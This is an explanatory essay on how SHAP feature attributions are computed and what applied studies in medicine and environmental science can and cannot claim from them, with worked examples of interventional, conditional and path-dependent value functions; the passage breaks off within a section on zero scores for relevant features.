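# Do the theoretical limits of Shapley explanations undermine the applied research that relies on them?

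## What a Shapley explanation computes and what studies claim from it

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For each prediction, it gives every input of the model a score, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the arithmetic in game theory in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Researchers in medicine, finance and the natural sciences now use SHAP on models too complicated to understand directly, and many draw conclusions from the scores about diseases, borrowers or ecosystems. Other researchers have proved that the scores cannot support some conclusions of this sort. How much those proofs undermine the applied research depends on what a score is and what people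 claim from it.

### A typical study

Ghiasi, Darroudi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Hypertension Incidence*, studied 8,237 people in north-eastern Iran who did not have hypertension (high blood pressure) at the outset. Over ten years, 2,548 of them developed it. The researchers trained five kinds of model to predict who would, using age, body mass index, blood tests and similar measurements. The best was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.79, which means that, given a random person who developed hypertension and a random person who did not, it assigns the first a higher risk 79% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%.

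They then ranked the XGBoost model's inputs by SHAP score. Age came first (0.189), followed by blood copper (0.146), body mass index (0.086), triglycerides, HDL cholesterol, glucose and uric acid. The paper's conclusion calls these seven "the most significant risk factors".

The ranking places copper above body mass index, an undisputed risk factor for hypertension, although the same paper's introduction describes copper's role as unclear. A reader could easily take the plot as evidence about that role. Environmental researchers read such plots in much the same way. According to the scoping review *Applications of Machine Learning in the Research of Heavy Metal(loid)s-Related Risk*, the search for "risk drivers" accounts for the largest share of cases in that literature, and researchers identify the key drivers from importance rankings and plots.

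Each of the five hypertension models is a function that takes a row of numbers about one person, called features, and returns an estimated risk. Training adjusts the function until its outputs fit people whose outcomes the researchers already know. A linear model is easy to read because it only multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. XGBoost builds a series of trees, which are small flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on an American health survey to predict deaths. The model had 6,765 trees, too many for a person to read.

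Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish between choosing a transparent model, whose structure people can inspect directly, and keeping an opaque model and applying an explanation technique afterwards, sometimes only by feeding in cases and reading off predictions. SHAP takes the second approach, so its explanation is a separate calculation on top of the model, with its own assumptions.

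### Dividing a payoff among players

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Shapley value with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. In an invented example, Ana alone earns the company 60, Ben alone earns it 20, and together they earn 100. If Ana arrives first, she adds 60 and Ben then adds 40. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ana then adds 80. Each person's Shapley value is the average amount they add over the two orders, which is 70 for Ana and 30 for Ben.

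For any number of players d, the formula is

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain player i. Here v(S) is the payoff that the group S earns by itself, and |S| is its number of members. The bracket on the right is what i adds by joining S, the marginal contribution. The fraction is the share of all d! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For Ana both fractions are 1/2, and the formula gives half of 60 plus half of 80.

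Shapley justified dividing the money this way with four requirements, or axioms, and only the formula above satisfies all of them. Efficiency means that the shares add up to what the whole group earns. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share. The dummy axiom means that a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Additivity means that when people play two games at once, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

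The proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) starts with simple games, one for each possible group, which have value 1 if every member of the group is present and 0 otherwise. A player outside the group adds nothing, so the dummy axiom sets that player's share to zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally among them. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so additivity fixes every share. The company above is 60 times the game for Ana alone, plus 20 times the game for Ben alone, plus 20 times the game for both together. Ana gets 60 plus half of the last 20, which is again 70.

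### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named SHAP and applied the uniqueness result to model explanations. They considered explanations that add a base value and one score for each feature present, a form six existing methods already shared. Among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the base value and the scores sum to the prediction. Missingness means that a missing feature scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

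The theorem guarantees a unique explanation of a prediction only after the researcher has chosen a value function. This is a rule for what the model "predicts" when only some features are known, say a person's age and copper level. The rule is necessary because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a machine-learning model is not a game. The formula requires a payoff for every group of features, but the model gives an output only for a complete row. The usual rules fill in the unknown features from background data, either ignoring or respecting their correlation with the known ones.

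The values chosen to replace unknown features can greatly change the scores, even in a tiny model. Sarpong and Commey use the product f = x₁x₂ and the case (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. If an unknown feature takes the value 0, learning only one feature leaves the prediction at 0, so each feature scores 1/2. If an unknown x₁ takes the value 1 instead, while an unknown x₂ still takes 0, learning x₁ changes nothing, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The model and the case are the same, and each pair of scores is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its game.

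The axioms also apply to the game rather than the model, and Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A dummy is a player who adds nothing in the game. Under some value functions, a feature that is absent from the model's formula is not a dummy, because it adds something through its correlation with features that are in the formula.

### A linear model worked through

A simple example is the model f = 2x₁ − x₂. The average of x₁ in the data is 3 and the average of x₂ is 5, so the average prediction is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. The case to explain is (4, 4), with a prediction of 2 × 4 − 4 = 4. The Shapley scores for x₁ and x₂ must add up to 3, the difference between this prediction and the average.

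Let each unknown feature take its average value. (For a linear model this gives the same result as averaging over all the background data while ignoring correlations.) The four payoffs are:

- neither feature known: 1
- only x₁ known: 2 × 4 − 5 = 3
- only x₂ known: 2 × 3 − 4 = 2
- both known: 4

If x₁ comes first it adds 3 − 1 = 2, and if it comes second it adds 4 − 2 = 2. The other feature adds 1 in either position. The scores are therefore 2 and 1, which sum to 3 as they should. The order makes no difference because the two features do not interact. In any linear model, the score of feature j is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, bⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ). Lundberg and Lee derive this formula by assuming that the features are independent.

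The coefficient of x₂ is −1, so a higher x₂ always lowers the prediction. Its score is nevertheless +1 because x₂ is below average in this case, 4 against an average of 5, which raises the prediction. For a case with x₂ = 6, the score would be −1. It would also be −1 for the original case if the background data had an average x₂ of 3, even though neither the model nor the case would have changed.

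This causes little trouble in a linear model, because readers can look at the coefficient directly. A model with 6,765 trees has no such coefficient, and the Shapley score is often the only number a paper reports.

### How researchers compute and plot the scores

The Shapley formula includes every possible group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each feature added. Ghiasi and colleagues list 31 variables, and 31 features form more than two billion groups. In practice, researchers therefore rely on two shortcuts.

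KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, works with any model. It samples groups of features, evaluates the value function for each group, and writes each group as a row of ones and zeros that mark which features are known. It then fits a weighted linear regression to those rows. Very small and very large groups get the most weight. With four features, for example, a group of one or three gets twice the weight of a group of two. If the regression includes every group, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With only a sample, they are estimates that vary somewhat from run to run.

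TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, works only for models made of trees and needs no sampling of groups. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so the algorithm can go through each tree leaf by leaf and keep count of the groups that matter there. It then adds up the results across trees, which additivity allows. This saves a lot of processor time. For a dataset of kidney patients with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of it to reach low-variance scores. Users of TreeSHAP often call its scores "exact", meaning that they contain no sampling error from the choice of groups. The scores still depend on which of TreeSHAP's two value functions is used.

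This gives one score for each feature in each case. To summarize a feature across all cases, researchers usually drop the signs of its scores and average them, which gives the mean absolute score. Suppose the linear model's data consist of two cases, (4, 4) and (2, 6), whose feature averages are 3 and 5. The scores are 2 and 1 for one case and −2 and −1 for the other. A plain average would be zero for both features, but the mean absolute scores are 2 and 1, so a bar chart would rank x₁ first.

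Some papers also convert these averages into percentages, here 67% and 33%. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics, Climate Lag Effects, and Environmental Associations of Vegetation Cover*, a study of the Western Sichuan Plateau, divides each feature's mean absolute score by the total. The study then interprets a larger value as a stronger contribution to the spatial variation of the vegetation cover. But the formula divides up the size of changes in a model's output, so this interpretation requires at least a model that predicts the vegetation well and for the right reasons. *Spatiotemporal interaction and attribution analysis of ecosystem health and human activities* uses the percentages (17.15% for temperature, 15.25% for erosion by rainfall, 14.90% for economic output) to identify the "main determinants" of the relationship between ecosystem health and human activity. Reporting such figures to two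 decimal places suggests more precision than their meaning supports.

Averaging also hides whose scores are large. A feature that shifts every prediction by 0.1 and a feature that shifts one prediction in a hundred by 10 get bars of the same length. Lundberg and colleagues designed the beeswarm plot for this reason. It has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each person. The dot's horizontal position is the person's score for that feature, and dots that would overlap are stacked. Colour shows whether the person's value for the feature is low (blue) or high (red). In the linear example, the row for x₂ would have its blue dot on the right and its red dot on the left, from which a careful reader could infer that the coefficient is negative. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality data, the rows for many medical tests had long tails to the right, which come from a few people whose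 abnormal results greatly raised their predicted risk.

The horizontal axis has the units of the model's output, which for a risk model may be log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) instead of probability. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. *Development and temporal validation of an explainable machine learning model*, a study of foot ulcers in diabetes, reports a mean absolute score of 1.787 for a composite blood index called ANLR. The top feature of a model for intensive-care patients may get 0.35, but we can't conclude from these scores which feature matters more for health.

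### Four kinds of claim

Researchers draw several different conclusions from the same plot, and the differences are easy to miss because the conclusions are worded similarly. The table sorts them, using copper and hypertension as an example. Its sentences imitate the style of published papers but are not quotations.

| Kind of claim | How it might read | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the model: how a fitted model's prediction divides among its inputs | "Copper made the second-largest average contribution to the model's predictions." | Computing the scores again with the same value function and background data |
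| Claim about response: how the output would change if an input changed | "At a higher copper level, the model would give this patient a higher risk." | Entering the higher value and running the model |
| Claim about the data: how variables are associated in the population studied | "People with more copper in their blood developed hypertension more often." | Comparing people in the cohort, and then in a fresh sample |
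| Causal claim: what would happen in the world if a variable were changed | "Lowering copper levels would prevent some cases of hypertension." | A trial, or an observational study designed to deal with confounding |

Some studies carefully limit their claims to the fitted model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* ranks average breathing rate first, with a mean absolute score of 0.3504, ahead of age at 0.2670, and states that the patterns describe the fitted model's behaviour. In the diabetes study, several features are composite indices that share ingredients, so the paper says the ranking should be read as "model-specific attribution" and not as independent or causal importance.

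Claims about response often take the form of thresholds. In *Revealing nonlinear and interaction mechanisms of resource and environmental carrying capacity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an index of environmental strain in 31 Chinese provincial regions and found that beyond 50,000 tons of pollutants in wastewater, the index rises as discharge rises. They read thresholds from plots of the feature's value against its score, with one dot for each observation. Such a plot compares different observations, so it doesn't show what would happen if one region's discharge increased while everything else stayed the same. The researchers had also computed the index themselves from 18 indicators, including wastewater pollutants, and trained the model to imitate the result. The threshold may therefore reflect their formula more than the condition of rivers.

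*Explainable Mortality Prediction for Liver Transplant Candidates with Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports positive scores for high bilirubin, large tumours and high creatinine, and infers that higher values imply a higher probability of death on the waiting list. This is a claim about patients, but the scores alone establish only that the model behaves as if it were true. The claim could well be true, and the patient records could confirm it without any model.

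*Time-updated explainable machine learning predicts short-term mortality in peritoneal dialysis patients* comes close to a causal claim when it describes the modifiable features among the top-ranked ones, such as C-reactive protein and haemoglobin, as "actionable intervention targets". The paper also appeals to the established clinical relevance of these measurements, which may be enough to justify the description. If so, the ranking adds little to the justification.

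Many sentences fit more than one row. *Machine learning-based mortality prediction models for emergency department patients* reports that higher lactate in the blood "consistently increased mortality risk" and cites a SHAP plot. If "risk" means the model's output, this is a claim about response. The sentence could also mean that patients with high lactate died more often, or that lactate does harm. Lundberg and colleagues, who invented TreeSHAP, also mix these kinds of claim. They present their mortality analysis as identifying risk factors "in the general US population", but the scores they computed describe a model of 14,407 survey participants. They do have some support for moving from the model to the population, because the model reproduced a known bend in the risk curve for blood pressure.

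The same team ran a simulation that shows why the step needs support. They generated outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the dependence more curved, a linear model fitted to the data began to put weight on other features. A perfectly accurate explanation of that model would have credited those features, even though they played no part in producing the outcomes.

For the same reason, a limit proved for one kind of claim may not apply to another. In the linear example, the score of +1 for x₂ is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that increasing x₂ would raise the prediction. A theorem that rules out inferring from scores how predictions respond to changes in a feature therefore doesn't affect the intensive-care ranking as a description of a model, though it may invalidate the wastewater threshold. Similarly, the axioms and the exactness of TreeSHAP don't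 support a causal claim about copper, even when a study cites them near one. Determining which studies a limit affects requires first identifying the kind of claim it concerns. Any claim based on a score also depends on the value function used to compute that score. The first difficulty in choosing a value function is practical, since a model cannot run on a row with missing values.

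## How a feature is removed from a model that needs every input

The hypertension model can't calculate a person's risk from age alone, yet the Shapley formula needs a payoff for that case too.

One solution is to train a separate model for each group of features. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, did this for a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, from which they predicted whether a person had taken LSD. It took 1,024 models. With the 31 variables of the hypertension study it would take more than two billion, and the scores would describe that whole collection instead of the one model a clinic might use. SHAP therefore keeps the single model and fills in the unknown features. There are two main rules for doing so:

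- interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the known values of the case, X_rest for the values of all other features, and E for an average. Under the interventional rule, the software takes every background row, replaces the known features with the case's values, runs the model, and averages the outputs. Under the conditional rule, the average includes only values that occur together with the known ones. If we know only that a person is 80, interventional SHAP fills in the blood pressures of people of all ages, while conditional SHAP fills in those of 80-year-olds.

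The two rules agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but KernelSHAP calculates the interventional average, which they justified as an approximation under independence. Medical and financial features are rarely independent, so researchers soon argued about whether the approximation was a defect.

### A feature and its exact copy

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the model is f = x₁. Both features have a mean of 0. The case to explain is (2, 2), for which the model predicts 2.

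| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, neither known | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff, only x₁ known | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff, only x₂ known | 0 | 2 |
| Payoff, both known | 2 | 2 |
| **Score of x₁** | 2 | 1 |
| **Score of x₂** | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under the interventional rule, x₁ still varies freely around its mean of 0, so the average output is 0. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 2 implies x₁ = 2, so the output is 2.

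Conditional SHAP thus gives half the credit to a column that the model never uses. The same thing happens with real data. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model to data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The fitting method kept only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven still received nonzero conditional scores.

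Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it runs the model on rows such as (2, −1), in which the copy differs from the original. These inputs are off-support, meaning that no such row exists in the data. They cause no problem for f = x₁, which ignores the second column. The model g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ gives the same prediction as f whenever the two columns are equal, so no test on real cases could tell the two models apart. But for the case (2, 2), the interventional scores of g are 22 and −20, while its conditional scores are still 1 and 1.

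### The case for the interventional rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended the interventional rule with a causal argument. They distinguished a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Age and blood pressure rise together in people, but a programmer can change one number without changing the other. The output depends only on the numbers entered, so these are its causes, whatever causes what in the body. Setting some inputs by hand is an intervention, and averaging the output while the rest vary as usual gives the interventional average. Conditioning on an input, by contrast, brings in the influence of every other input correlated with it.

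"Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI: A Causal Problem" concludes that KernelSHAP was already correct and that attempts to "improve" it by estimating the conditional average were a mistake. Its argument is about how a model's inputs cause its output, so it supports a claim about the model but not a causal claim about patients.

They also ran an experiment on motion data from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared both kinds of score with the correct answer. The interventional scores came closer. However, the correct answer they used was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the interventional score. The experiment therefore shows how much the two versions differ on correlated data, but it can't show which is right.

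### The case for staying close to the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, took the opposite side and extended KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional average. In one simulation with ten features, the original KernelSHAP had a mean error of 1.18, and their best method had a mean error of 0.20. TreeSHAP did no better than KernelSHAP. But the simulation treated the conditional scores as the true ones, so this comparison is as circular as the one by Janzing and colleagues, though it favours the opposite side.

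In their banking example, they trained an XGBoost model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account activity, many of them highly correlated, and added up the scores within 12 groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. A bank that had to tell this customer what counted against the application would give a different answer depending on the method.

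Frye and colleagues focus on the off-support inputs. If some features are tied together in the data, as x₁ and x₂ are above, one can add any multiple of x₁ − x₂ to a model without changing its predictions on real cases. Each such addition changes the interventional scores, so they depend partly on behaviour that training never tested. An addition can also reduce the score of an influential feature to zero. Conditional scores are the same for all models that agree on the data.

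One experiment compared the interventional and conditional rules on a task where neither rule defines the correct answer. Each row had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In one row out of a hundred, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations failed to do so with very little noise, and two-thirds failed with the most noise. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations failed because filling in removed features can mix readings near 1 with readings near 0, which makes a normal row look like an outlier.

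This is the best evidence for the conditional side, but the task suits that side well because an outlier here is defined as a row that breaks the usual correlations. An advocate of the interventional rule could also reply that the model really does respond this way to the manufactured rows, and that the scores describe that response correctly.

The conditional rule is also hard to apply, because d features form 2ᵈ groups and researchers have to estimate a conditional distribution for each. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious estimate, which averages only over rows that match the case exactly, can go badly wrong. If every measurement in the case is unique to that person, knowing any one feature leaves a single matching row. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, even those the model doesn't use. Accepting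 near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match must be. Aas and colleagues assume a shape for the distribution or weight rows by their similarity to the case, while Frye and colleagues train an additional neural network. A conditional score can therefore be wrong because the estimate is wrong, even when the rule suits the question.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes combining the two rules by applying the interventional rule only to realistic inputs. But when x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the only realistic row with x₂ = 2 also has x₁ = 2, so this method gives the same scores as the conditional rule.

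### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. They recommend the interventional rule for understanding a particular model and the conditional rule for using a model to learn about the world.

In the first, a lender's model predicts default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. For each applicant, the researchers set features to their average value one at a time, in the order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order than with the conditional order, which wasted steps on features that were merely correlated with the ones the model used. This result is expected for this type of model, because a feature's interventional score exactly equals the change in log-odds when the feature moves to its mean.

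In the second example, biologists want to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended only on 40 of them, chosen at random. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by their average conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because a causal gene that the Lasso had dropped could still receive credit through genes correlated with it. Genes with no effect can receive credit in the same way, so such a ranking is a list of candidates for further experiments. Chen and colleagues also point out that fitting an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, would spread out the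 interventional scores too.

The choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on whether a SHAP-based claim is about the model or the data. A claim about the model needs interventional scores, because only these are guaranteed to be zero for a feature that the model doesn't use. For a claim about the data, conditional scores are more relevant, provided the model is good. Frye and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional payoff for a group of features is the true probability of the outcome given those features. In their LSD example, the conditional scores of a single model, unlike the interventional scores, agreed with the scores from all 1,024 separately trained models, which measured how much each drug added to predictive accuracy. If copper in the blood rises with age, a high conditional score for copper might arise partly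 because copper helps predict age. That score would be informative about the cohort but misleading about how the model uses copper.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between conditional and interventional methods a "catch-22". The conditional method needs a model of how all the features are related, while the interventional method relies on the explained model's outputs for inputs it was never trained on. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, the interventional method will fill in values that don't equal that product.

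The conditional rule also requires deciding which features count as players. Suppose a model's output is the product of two independent features, A and B, each with a mean of 0, and both equal 1 in the case to explain. Each gets a conditional score of 1/2. If C, an exact copy of B, is added to the list of features, A's score rises to 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each, by the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive. A's score changes even though A is independent of C and the model's predictions stay the same.

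Kumar and colleagues also think that settling the dispute would not give users what they want. For the same product and the case A = 10 and B = 0.1, the prediction is again 1, and each feature again scores 1/2 under either rule, although A is far from its average and B is close to its own. People who ask for an explanation usually have a contrast in mind, such as why their application failed when a neighbour's succeeded, but SHAP compares the prediction with an average that may not be the prediction for any real person. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood what SHAP plots represent and still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. These objections apply to SHAP as a general-purpose explanation and do not rule out narrower uses in which the contrast is clear and the reader knows what the number means.

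### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version to use, and even about which is standard. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), which calculates guaranteed bounds on Shapley scores for neural networks, uses what it calls the "standard marginal value function" (marginal is another word for interventional). *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version "has become standard".

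The arguments have changed little. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional scores, repeats the objection that a model's output for implausible combinations of inputs has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favors the conditional rule because the alternatives put too much weight on a model's algebraic form, as the scores of 22 and −20 above illustrate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accepts that the interventional rule has a principled causal meaning and notes that much recent work on methods has adopted it. The paper itself focuses on conditional importance, for which existing packages give no confidence intervals with established guarantees. Anyone who ranks features with these packages therefore cannot reliably tell how much of the ranking is due to chance.

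In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest treats every unknown feature as independent of all the others, and so draws each from a different background row. This creates even more off-support inputs than the usual interventional method, which takes all the unknown values from the same row. How clear an explanation seems is evidently a poor guide to how realistic its inputs are. An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows that the choice between these methods can change even the sum of the scores. Suppose that half the rows are (0, 0), half are (1, 1), and the model is x₁x₂. The average prediction over whole rows is 0.5. If we draw the two values separately, both are 1 only a quarter of the time, and the average drops to 0.25. The scores for the case (1, 1) then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

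### What TreeSHAP does by default

Many applied studies use TreeSHAP, which complicates the choice by offering a third rule. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists three common ways to treat missing features in tree models. Baseline SHAP replaces them with one fixed set of values. Background SHAP draws them from a background dataset, which is the interventional rule. Path-dependent SHAP uses only the tree. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

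People often regard path-dependent SHAP as a version of conditional SHAP, but it can differ from both main rules. Take 100 training cases with two binary features, x₁ and x₂. In 50 cases both features are 0, in 40 both are 1, and in the other 10 only x₁ is 1. The tree first splits on x₁ and outputs 0 if x₁ is 0. Otherwise it splits on x₂ and outputs the value of x₂. The case to explain is (1, 1).

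| | Interventional | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, neither known | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Payoff, only x₁ known | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Payoff, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Payoff, both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| **Score of x₂** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

When only x₁ is known, the path-dependent payoff equals the conditional one, because the tree stores how x₂ is distributed among cases with x₁ = 1. When only x₂ is known, it equals the interventional payoff, because the tree splits on x₁ first and doesn't store how x₁ depends on x₂. The path-dependent rule therefore ranks the features in the opposite order from the other two rules. Frye and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their LSD data, where TreeSHAP scores roughly followed the interventional ones but were higher for features that the trees split on early.

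The rule a study used depends on how the researchers called the software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* states that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional rule by default. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) reports that the default is path-dependent when the user supplies no background dataset. These statements are compatible because the interventional rule needs background data. By default, then, a researcher who passes only the fitted model gets path-dependent scores, and one who also passes some data gets interventional scores. The defaults have also changed. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the developers had altered the tree software in line with their argument. Readers therefore can't tell which value function a study used if it reports only that it used TreeSHAP. KernelSHAP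 always needs background data and gives interventional scores, while shapr gives conditional ones.

One reason to leave the background out is speed. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent method as efficient and the background method as potentially slow. The standard package's running time grows with the number of cases explained times the number of background rows. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) estimates that the package would need several days with a large fraud-detection dataset as background, even for shallow trees, and offers a faster algorithm. Researchers who use a background often use only a small sample, which adds some random variation to scores labeled exact in the software.

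### Compared with whom?

The choice of background data also changes which question the explanation answers. Suppose a model calculates stroke risk, in percentage points, as 0.4 × age + 0.2 × systolic blood pressure − 30. For a patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150, the predicted risk is 28 + 30 − 30 = 28. The table explains this prediction against three backgrounds, using invented numbers.

| Background | Mean age | Mean pressure | Average risk | Score of age | Score of pressure |
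|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients of the clinic | 65 | 130 | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| Healthy people | 40 | 120 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Patients aged 70 | 70 | 135 | 25 | 0 | 3 |

This patient is at risk mainly because of blood pressure when compared with the clinic's other patients, but mainly because of age when compared with healthy people. Both answers are correct, and a doctor might want either, but a report that "blood pressure was the most important factor" is meaningless unless it names the comparison group. Kumar and colleagues express the question behind each set of scores as "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is a case from the background.

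The last row follows a suggestion by Sundararajan and Najmi. For loan decisions, they propose comparing the applicant with a case that has the same unchangeable features, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant could change. Age scores 0 in that row even though the model relies on it heavily. Such a background can be sensible for advising a patient but very bad for finding out whether the model discriminates by age.

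Scores averaged over many people also depend on the background. If a hospital explains predictions for its patients using healthy people as the background, age will get a high mean absolute score simply because the two groups differ in age. A second hospital that uses the same model but takes its own patients as the background may publish a different ranking, and readers could mistake the difference for a medical finding.

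### What a paper has to report

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a study that gives a Shapley value without its value function "has reported an underdetermined quantity". They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report Shapley values, and three of the items are needed to define the value itself: the output being explained (such as a probability or log-odds), the background data with the number of rows, and the value function. A study that uses conditional scores should also report how it estimated the conditional distributions, since different estimates give different scores. For TreeSHAP, the software version and settings also matter.

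For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional scores when features are related by construction. Their model report for a credit-risk study specifies interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 rows from the training data and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) needs only a short remark to state that it uses the interventional rule, give the formula for the conditional one, and explain what each would require.

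For copper and hypertension, one sentence would be enough to describe the method: "Scores are interventional TreeSHAP values for the log-odds of hypertension, with 1,000 randomly chosen participants as background." A reader would then know that a high score for copper can't come merely from its correlation with age, and that some of the rows used to compute it may combine a copper level and an age that never occur together.

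## Whether a score near zero shows that a feature is unused

Researchers often rank features in a bar chart of mean absolute scores and leave the lowest-scoring ones out of the rest of the analysis. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten examples of how scientists use these averages. A study of wastewater treatment examined the top 4 of 32 features more closely, and a study of ageing identified the top 20 of 48. A study of alcohol misuse counted a feature as significant if its mean absolute score was at least twice the average.

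According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, scientists often mention that low-scoring features could be removed from a model but are careful about actually removing them. A team that removes a feature can retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls. This check is missing when a team keeps the model and only reports that the feature doesn't matter.

Under the interventional rule, the Shapley axioms guarantee that a feature the model never uses scores zero, but they do not guarantee that a feature scoring zero is unused. In the linear model f = 2x₁ − x₂, for example, x₁ has a coefficient of 2 but scores zero whenever it equals its average of 3. This zero is easy to understand, and x₁ gets nonzero scores at other values. But a zero can also arise in a single prediction for less obvious reasons, and in some models a feature that matters scores zero in every case in the data.

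### Zero in a single prediction

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley scores with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features fixes the prediction for a given case if keeping their values unchanged guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature would mean it no longer fixes the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

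*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, a tree with two yes-or-no features in which all four rows are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1). Whenever x₁ is 1 the output is 1, so x₁ fixes the prediction by itself. Knowing only that x₂ is 1 leaves two possible outputs, 1.5 and 1. The only minimal set therefore contains just x₁, which makes x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant. The payoffs are:

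- neither feature known: (−0.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75
- only x₁ known: 1
- only x₂ known: (1.5 + 1) / 2 = 1.25
- both known: 1

The feature x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its average, which is its score, is 0. The other feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. Only the other feature gets a nonzero score, even though x₁ determines the prediction in this case and the other feature has no effect on it.

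The zero comes from averaging two contributions that have opposite signs because the features interact. The choice of value function doesn't cause it. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional rules agree, and every row that the calculation uses can occur. There is also no estimation error.

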